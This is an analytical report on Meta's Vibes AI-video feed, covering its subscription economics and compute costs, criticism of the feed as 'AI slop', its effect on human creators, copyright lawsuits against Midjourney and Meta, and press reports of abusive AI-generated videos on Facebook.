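Vibes videos that people share on Instagram can appear near ads, but this may not bring in much extra money. If a viewer has time for 50 reels and one of them is Ana's AI-generated tortoise, it replaces a filmed reel that Meta could have shown without paying to make it. Meta gains only if the AI videos get people to watch for longer or attract people who wouldn't otherwise have opened Instagram. The same applies to the Vibes app if its users would otherwise have been watching Reels.

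### Charging people to make more

Meta was planning to charge for AI videos before news of the separate app broke. On 26 January 2026, it confirmed to TechCrunch that it would test paid subscriptions (Lacsina, 2026, *Meta to test premium subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp*). Storyboard18 reported that these would include Vibes. People would be able to make a limited number of videos for free and subscribe to make more each month.

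Meta introduced subscriptions, but as part of a bundle called Meta One. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* reported in May that two AI plans, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, would start in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Both offered more images, videos and advanced reasoning than free users got. Bell's (2026) *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* reported that Meta launched a wider range of plans on 15 September, priced from $2.99 to $499 a month.

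Meta says on its help page for the $19.99 Premium plan that Meta One is in "limited testing." It promises subscribers a larger monthly allowance for generating images and videos but doesn't give a number. It lists Meta AI, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp as examples of where they can use the plan, and doesn't mention the Vibes app. The allowance probably covers at least the vibes that people make in the Meta AI app.

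Free users have a daily limit. When they reach it, they can wait for it to refresh or pay for a plan, according to Meta. Subscribers who use up their allowance have to wait until their next billing period. These limits cap the number of videos each user can make, which is the part of the formula that made the results so poor for keen makers.

Whether a subscription pays for itself depends on how many videos it allows. Meta bills for the Premium plan through Apple's and Google's app stores. If the store kept 30%, Meta would receive about $14 of the $19.99. That would cover ten videos a month at $1.30 each, or nearly 140 at ten cents. At the same costs, the $7.99 plan would cover four videos or about 55. Some subscribers won't use their whole allowance, but those who pay for more videos are likely to make a lot of them.

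Meta One shows some signs of demand. It had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by mid-September, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*. That total includes people who hadn't paid yet, and others may have subscribed for WhatsApp features or help running a business. If all 15 million paid $7.99 a month, they would bring in about $1.4 billion a year before app store fees. That would be a large sum for a video app, but under 1% of Meta's advertising income.

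Meta also has to persuade people to try its AI. In a survey of American internet users, nine in ten had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it, according to EMARKETER's *Meta AI's paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*.

### Meta can pay, but it may have better uses for the chips

Meta could easily afford to keep running the Vibes app at its present size. The app had an estimated 136,000 monthly Android users in August. If they all made videos often, at a cost of $1.30 each, generating the videos would cost about $10.6 million a month, or less than 0.1% of Meta's advertising income. If they mostly watched, and each video cost ten cents to generate, the monthly cost would be about $41,000. The total for Vibes would be higher because people also make videos in the Meta AI app.

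Meta also already has advertisers and can promote Vibes on Instagram without buying ads. OpenAI was still testing ads in ChatGPT when it closed Sora, and according to Forbes it had lost more than $12 billion in a single quarter. Meta can therefore wait longer than OpenAI could for video generation to become cheaper.

But OpenAI could probably have kept paying for Sora too. A loss of $1 million a day is about $365 million a year, less than 2% of the $20 billion in annual revenue OpenAI was projecting in late 2025. It closed Sora because it preferred to use the chips for something else.

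Meta faces a similar choice. Axios reported in March that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power for both research and products. Meta now needs chips for an assistant, an image model and a personal agent, as well as for the systems that choose ads. If any of these would earn more than Vibes from the same chips, Meta earns less by keeping Vibes, however little the app costs to run.

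This argument applies more to video generation than to the separate app. If Meta closed the Vibes app, its users could keep making the same videos in the Meta AI app, and Meta would still have to pay for them. Meta would save some staff time and the computing used by people who didn't switch. To free up most of the chips, as OpenAI did, Meta would have to stop offering AI videos or let people make far fewer of them.

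## What are the objections to a feed of only AI videos?

Critics say that AI videos are mostly junk, draw viewers away from people who film, depend on work that AI companies took without permission, and spread harmful material. Several lawsuits now test the copyright complaint, though the best-known one is against Midjourney, not Meta. The most serious reports of harmful AI videos concern Facebook, so they are only indirect evidence about Vibes.

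### "AI slop"

Journalists called Vibes "AI slop" from its first day. Slop is low-quality material that people make in bulk with AI. Merriam-Webster named "slop" its 2025 word of the year, according to Tangermann's *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark*.

*Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes what a new user saw in October 2025. A mouse in a blue suit breakdanced to "Party Rock Anthem" in front of women wearing mouse ears. The feed then showed a tidal wave, a waving cat, and Jesus handing out fish. The mouse video had 1,000 likes but only 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

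This was one person's visit about two weeks after launch, when the feed had had little chance to adapt to Dorn's tastes. Meta has since added speech, lip sync and a way to put friends in the videos. But the waving cat still illustrates a lasting problem. A cat on TikTok is usually somebody's pet, so viewers can come back to see what it does next, whereas a generated cat does nothing more unless someone makes another clip of it.

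Social Media Today argued more broadly, in its article on the standalone app, that a video depends mainly on its idea and that most people's ideas for videos aren't very good. In its view, AI tools let people publish all of them anyway, and everyone else has to sift through the results.

Most filmed clips, like most AI videos, are probably dull. Viewers rarely see the dullest ones because the ranking software stops showing clips that people skip. Having many bad AI videos is therefore a problem only if the software can't find the good ones.

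Identifying the videos viewers prefer gets harder when videos are quick to make, because each one gets fewer views. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 clips a day, for a total of 100,000 views. If they post 100 videos between them, each video can get 1,000 views, which is enough to distinguish a clip that 60% of viewers finish from one that 40% finish. If they post 10,000 videos, each gets only ten views, and the worse clip would do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time by chance.

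Ranking software can reduce this problem by using other information, such as how well people liked the same user's earlier videos. Meta also limits how many videos free users can make each day, and people don't post everything they make. Bad videos therefore won't necessarily fill the Vibes feed, but a feed with many makers and few viewers will be worse at sorting good videos from bad ones.

### What the launch-day comments are worth

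People who replied to Zuckerberg's announcement on Instagram were mostly scornful. One of the top comments was just "ew", another said that nobody wanted the feed, and a third predicted that nobody would use it, according to Gánem.

These comments are a poor sample of what viewers think. They come from people who saw Zuckerberg's post and felt strongly enough to reply, and someone who thought Vibes looked mildly interesting would have had little reason to do so. The feed had only just opened, so few commenters could have spent much time on it. Comments also reach the top partly because other people enjoy them, which favours insults over fair reviews.

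The prediction that nobody would use Vibes was also wrong. The standalone app's small estimated audience is better evidence of weak demand than the jokes are, although Meta has offered the app in only some countries.

### Disliking the video or disliking AI

Someone who says "ew" may dislike the videos themselves or the fact that AI made them. An experiment can separate the two by showing the same clip to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one group that it's AI-generated. If that group likes the clip less, the label caused the difference. A different experiment can test whether viewers prefer filmed clips to AI ones when neither is labeled.

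Results from the general public would help predict how people respond to a vibe on Instagram, where it appears among filmed videos and may carry a label, but they would be much less useful for the Vibes app. People who strongly dislike AI videos are unlikely to install the app, so its users are more tolerant of them than average. They also know that every clip is AI-generated, so a label can't make one clip look worse than another.

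If a label makes a good clip less popular on Instagram, Meta might do better to keep AI videos in a separate app. But if people in that app get bored after a week, the label can't be the reason, and Meta would need better videos. The share of people who still open the app after a month is a more useful measure of its appeal to them than a rating of a single clip.

### What the feed offers

Vibes lets people make videos that they couldn't film. To make her clay tortoise video by hand, Ana would have to build a model tortoise and a miniature harbour, then photograph the tortoise repeatedly, moving it slightly each time. At 12 pictures a second, a ten-second clip needs 120 photographs, which is more work than most people will ever do for a funny idea.

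Even Social Media Today, which called AI videos "soulless", accepted that the tools could help some people turn engaging ideas into videos. They could be especially useful to someone who is too ill to go out filming, or who wants to say something without showing their face. The Stratechery essay also describes a favorable first impression of Vibes, so the early reaction wasn't all hostile.

A feed of only AI videos also has an advantage, because viewers know that everything in it is AI-generated. Someone who sees a flood carry away a bridge on Instagram may have to work out whether it happened, but a Vibes viewer knows it didn't without checking for a label or for visual errors such as extra fingers.

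A feed of only AI videos protects people from mistaking a generated event for a real one, but not from every false claim. For example, a cartoon doctor on Vibes could still recommend a useless medicine. The protection also ends when someone shares a video outside the app.

### Taking viewers from people who film

People who make videos for a living earn money from advertising, sponsors and sales, which all depend on an audience. If a viewer spends 20 minutes on Vibes instead of Reels, people who film their videos lose 20 minutes of that viewer's attention.

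Nobody has to install the Vibes app, which is a good answer to viewers who dislike AI videos but a weaker one to creators, who lose a viewer's attention whether or not she chose the app freely. But they would also lose it if she read a book, and they aren't entitled to her time, so they need a further reason to call the competition unfair. They might object that AI companies trained the models on their videos, or that Meta shows AI clips to people who came to see filmed ones.

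Cross-posting makes the latter objection plausible. Although the separate app is opt-in, someone who has deliberately avoided Vibes can still come across Ana's tortoise video on Reels, where a filmed clip could have appeared.

Videos from Sora have already spread this way. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes an account that repeatedly posted fake scenes of American immigration raids because Facebook's algorithm promoted them. In one video, an officer's badge reads "POICE" and another officer walks sideways with one leg passing through the other. The videos went viral despite these obvious mistakes. Facebook users could see them without the Sora app, so having a separate app didn't keep AI videos off Facebook.

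The standalone Vibes app can't have hurt creators much so far. Even if all of its estimated 136,000 monthly Android users watched for 20 minutes every day, which is a very generous assumption, the total would be about 45,000 hours a day. That is roughly half a second for each of the more than 300 million people in Brazil and Mexico.

Cross-posted videos could matter more because Instagram and Facebook have far more viewers. Their effect depends on how often the two apps recommend them and what people would have watched instead. Creators who film their videos would barely notice if Instagram showed one vibe in every 1,000 reels, but they would have good reason to complain if it showed one in ten. A setting that hid AI videos would let viewers avoid them, as they can when the videos are in a separate app, provided that Instagram could identify them reliably.

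Around the time Meta launched Vibes, YouTube announced a crackdown on generated and "inauthentic" content, according to Gánem. Social Media Today said Meta should encourage people to combine AI with their own work instead of promoting purely generated clips. Meta has since moved slightly in that direction by letting people restyle clips they filmed themselves.

### Training on other people's work

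Many artists and studios object that AI companies copied their work without asking or paying, then sold a tool that competes with them. The app notifies Ana when Ben shares a remix of her tortoise video, but gives nothing to an animator whose films helped to train the model.

On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, one of Meta's original partners on Vibes. It was the first case that major Hollywood studios brought against a generative AI company (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). Warner Bros. also sued, and the federal court in California has combined the cases.

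The studios say Midjourney infringed their copyrights both by copying their films to train its models and by giving subscribers pictures and videos of their characters. The *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), a court filing that sets out the claims, lists Darth Vader, Spider-Man, the Minions and Shrek among those characters. One of the prompts at issue is "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie".

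Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out that the studios put more weight on these results than on the training, unlike the plaintiffs in most earlier copyright suits against AI developers. This is probably a sensible tactic, because anyone can compare a generated Darth Vader with the original, while training happens out of sight.

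Midjourney's defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Midjourney argued that if the studios were building similar AI models, they were conceding that such models produce something new. The court didn't accept this in June 2026 because fair use depends on what Midjourney did with the films, according to the legal blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

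The same ruling let the studios withhold the prompts they had tried on Midjourney but left out of their complaint. Those prompts might have shown how hard it was to get a recognisable character. The two sides planned to sample from the tens of millions of subscriber prompts that involved the studios' works, and the court thought the withheld prompts mattered little next to those.

### Where the case stands

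The parties are still gathering evidence. On 29 September 2026, a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Midjourney must copy them, with their captions, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios should then be able to check which of their films Midjourney used, which may make the training claim easier to prove.

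Midjourney is also trying to get part of the case thrown out. In July, it argued that a service isn't liable just because some customers use it to infringe copyright, and that the studios hadn't accused it of encouraging infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Midjourney relied on a March Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability.

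The studios replied that this decision still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The judge hadn't ruled on the motion by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can still pursue their claim of direct infringement.

### Does the case affect Vibes?

Meta isn't a defendant, so a judgment against Midjourney wouldn't require Meta to do anything. If Vibes still uses a Midjourney model and the court restricts that model, Meta could lose a supplier. Meta has already started to replace its outside suppliers with Muse Image, so the loss would probably be only an inconvenience.

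The court's reasoning could matter much more. If it decides that training on films without permission isn't fair use, other copyright owners will cite that decision against other AI companies. If it holds Midjourney responsible for characters that subscribers request, studios could try the same argument against Meta when someone generates a video of Shrek on Vibes. Other courts might not agree, and Meta could point to differences in how it trained its models or what it blocks.

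The adult-film companies Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media have sued Meta, accusing it of downloading at least 2,396 of their films from pirate sources since 2018. According to TorrentFreak, they allege that Meta meant to use the films to train AI systems including its Movie Gen research model.

Meta tried to have the suit thrown out, but a judge ruled in June 2026 that it could proceed. The judge found that the companies had alleged enough to suggest a "coordinated effort" to gather data, according to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*. At this stage, a judge considers whether the accusations would make a valid case if true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Meta trained any models on the films, including the ones behind Vibes.

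Three YouTube creators have also sued Meta, alleging that it bypassed YouTube's technical protections to download videos in bulk and train AI on them. *Meta Latest To Be Accused Of YouTube Data Scraping For AI* (Weld, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 5 February, the day news of the standalone Vibes app broke. The creators' complaint is closer to the one about lost viewers, because they make online videos and may have to compete with Meta's AI clips.

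Similar suits against other developers have survived early attempts to dismiss them. In May 2026, a judge allowed the studios' case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator, to go ahead (Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026)). In October, a court also allowed YouTube creators to proceed with their suit against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over its video models (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). These rulings make it harder to argue that the copyright objection has no legal basis, though the AI companies could still win on fair use.

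Some people would still object to building a product from an animator's films without asking the animator, even if courts ruled it legal.

### Violent AI videos on Facebook

AI makes it easy to produce scenes that nobody could legally or decently film. In September 2026, *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) reported that a huge number of Facebook accounts were posting AI videos of adults beating and burning children or locking them in cages.

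Meta removed one of the worst accounts while Christian was reporting the story, but the account was back after the article came out and later disappeared again. In October, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026) reported that 19 more accounts with similar videos were all still up more than 24 hours after Christian sent them to Meta.

The next month, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Dupré, 2026) reported that many Facebook accounts were devoted to AI videos of coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. Meta at first said the videos didn't violate its standards, but changed its mind when the reporter followed up.

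These videos could do harm even though the victims in them aren't real. The athletes smile as if the touching were normal, and the article quotes the criticism that such videos are "normalizing behaviors that safeguarding efforts have spent decades trying to challenge". The worry is that children, or adults who should protect them, will learn to overlook real abuse. That fear is reasonable, but the number of accounts shows only how common the videos are, not how much they change anyone's behaviour.

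All three investigations are about Facebook. They don't establish that people made the videos with Meta's tools, or that anything similar appears on Vibes. The two services also differ in ways that should help Meta control what people see on Vibes:

| | Facebook | Vibes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where videos come from | Any camera or AI tool | Creation tools in Meta's apps and websites |
| When Meta can first block one | When someone uploads it | When someone enters a prompt or uploads material to animate |
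| Whether viewers know it's AI | Not always | Yes |

Meta can refuse to generate an abusive video on Vibes, but on Facebook it may not see the video until it is finished. People also have more to gain from posting AI videos on Facebook, because its audience is far larger. Christian linked much of the AI material there to people trying to make money from views.

But checking material before publication doesn't guarantee that Meta will catch harmful content. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported in September that Meta had approved hundreds of paid ads containing child sexual abuse material, although that is a separate problem from the AI videos.

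Knowing that the videos on Vibes are AI-generated also doesn't help much if the harm comes from making abuse look ordinary, because viewers can get used to a scene they know is fake. It does keep them from calling the police about a crime that never happened.

The Facebook cases also suggest that better detection wouldn't be enough. Users and reporters had pointed out the videos, and Meta still left many up, in some cases because it decided they were acceptable. If Meta applied the same judgement to Vibes, its filters could work as intended and still let similar videos through. Researchers could test this by entering borderline prompts, counting how many Vibes blocks, and reporting any abusive videos on the feed to see how long Meta takes to remove them.
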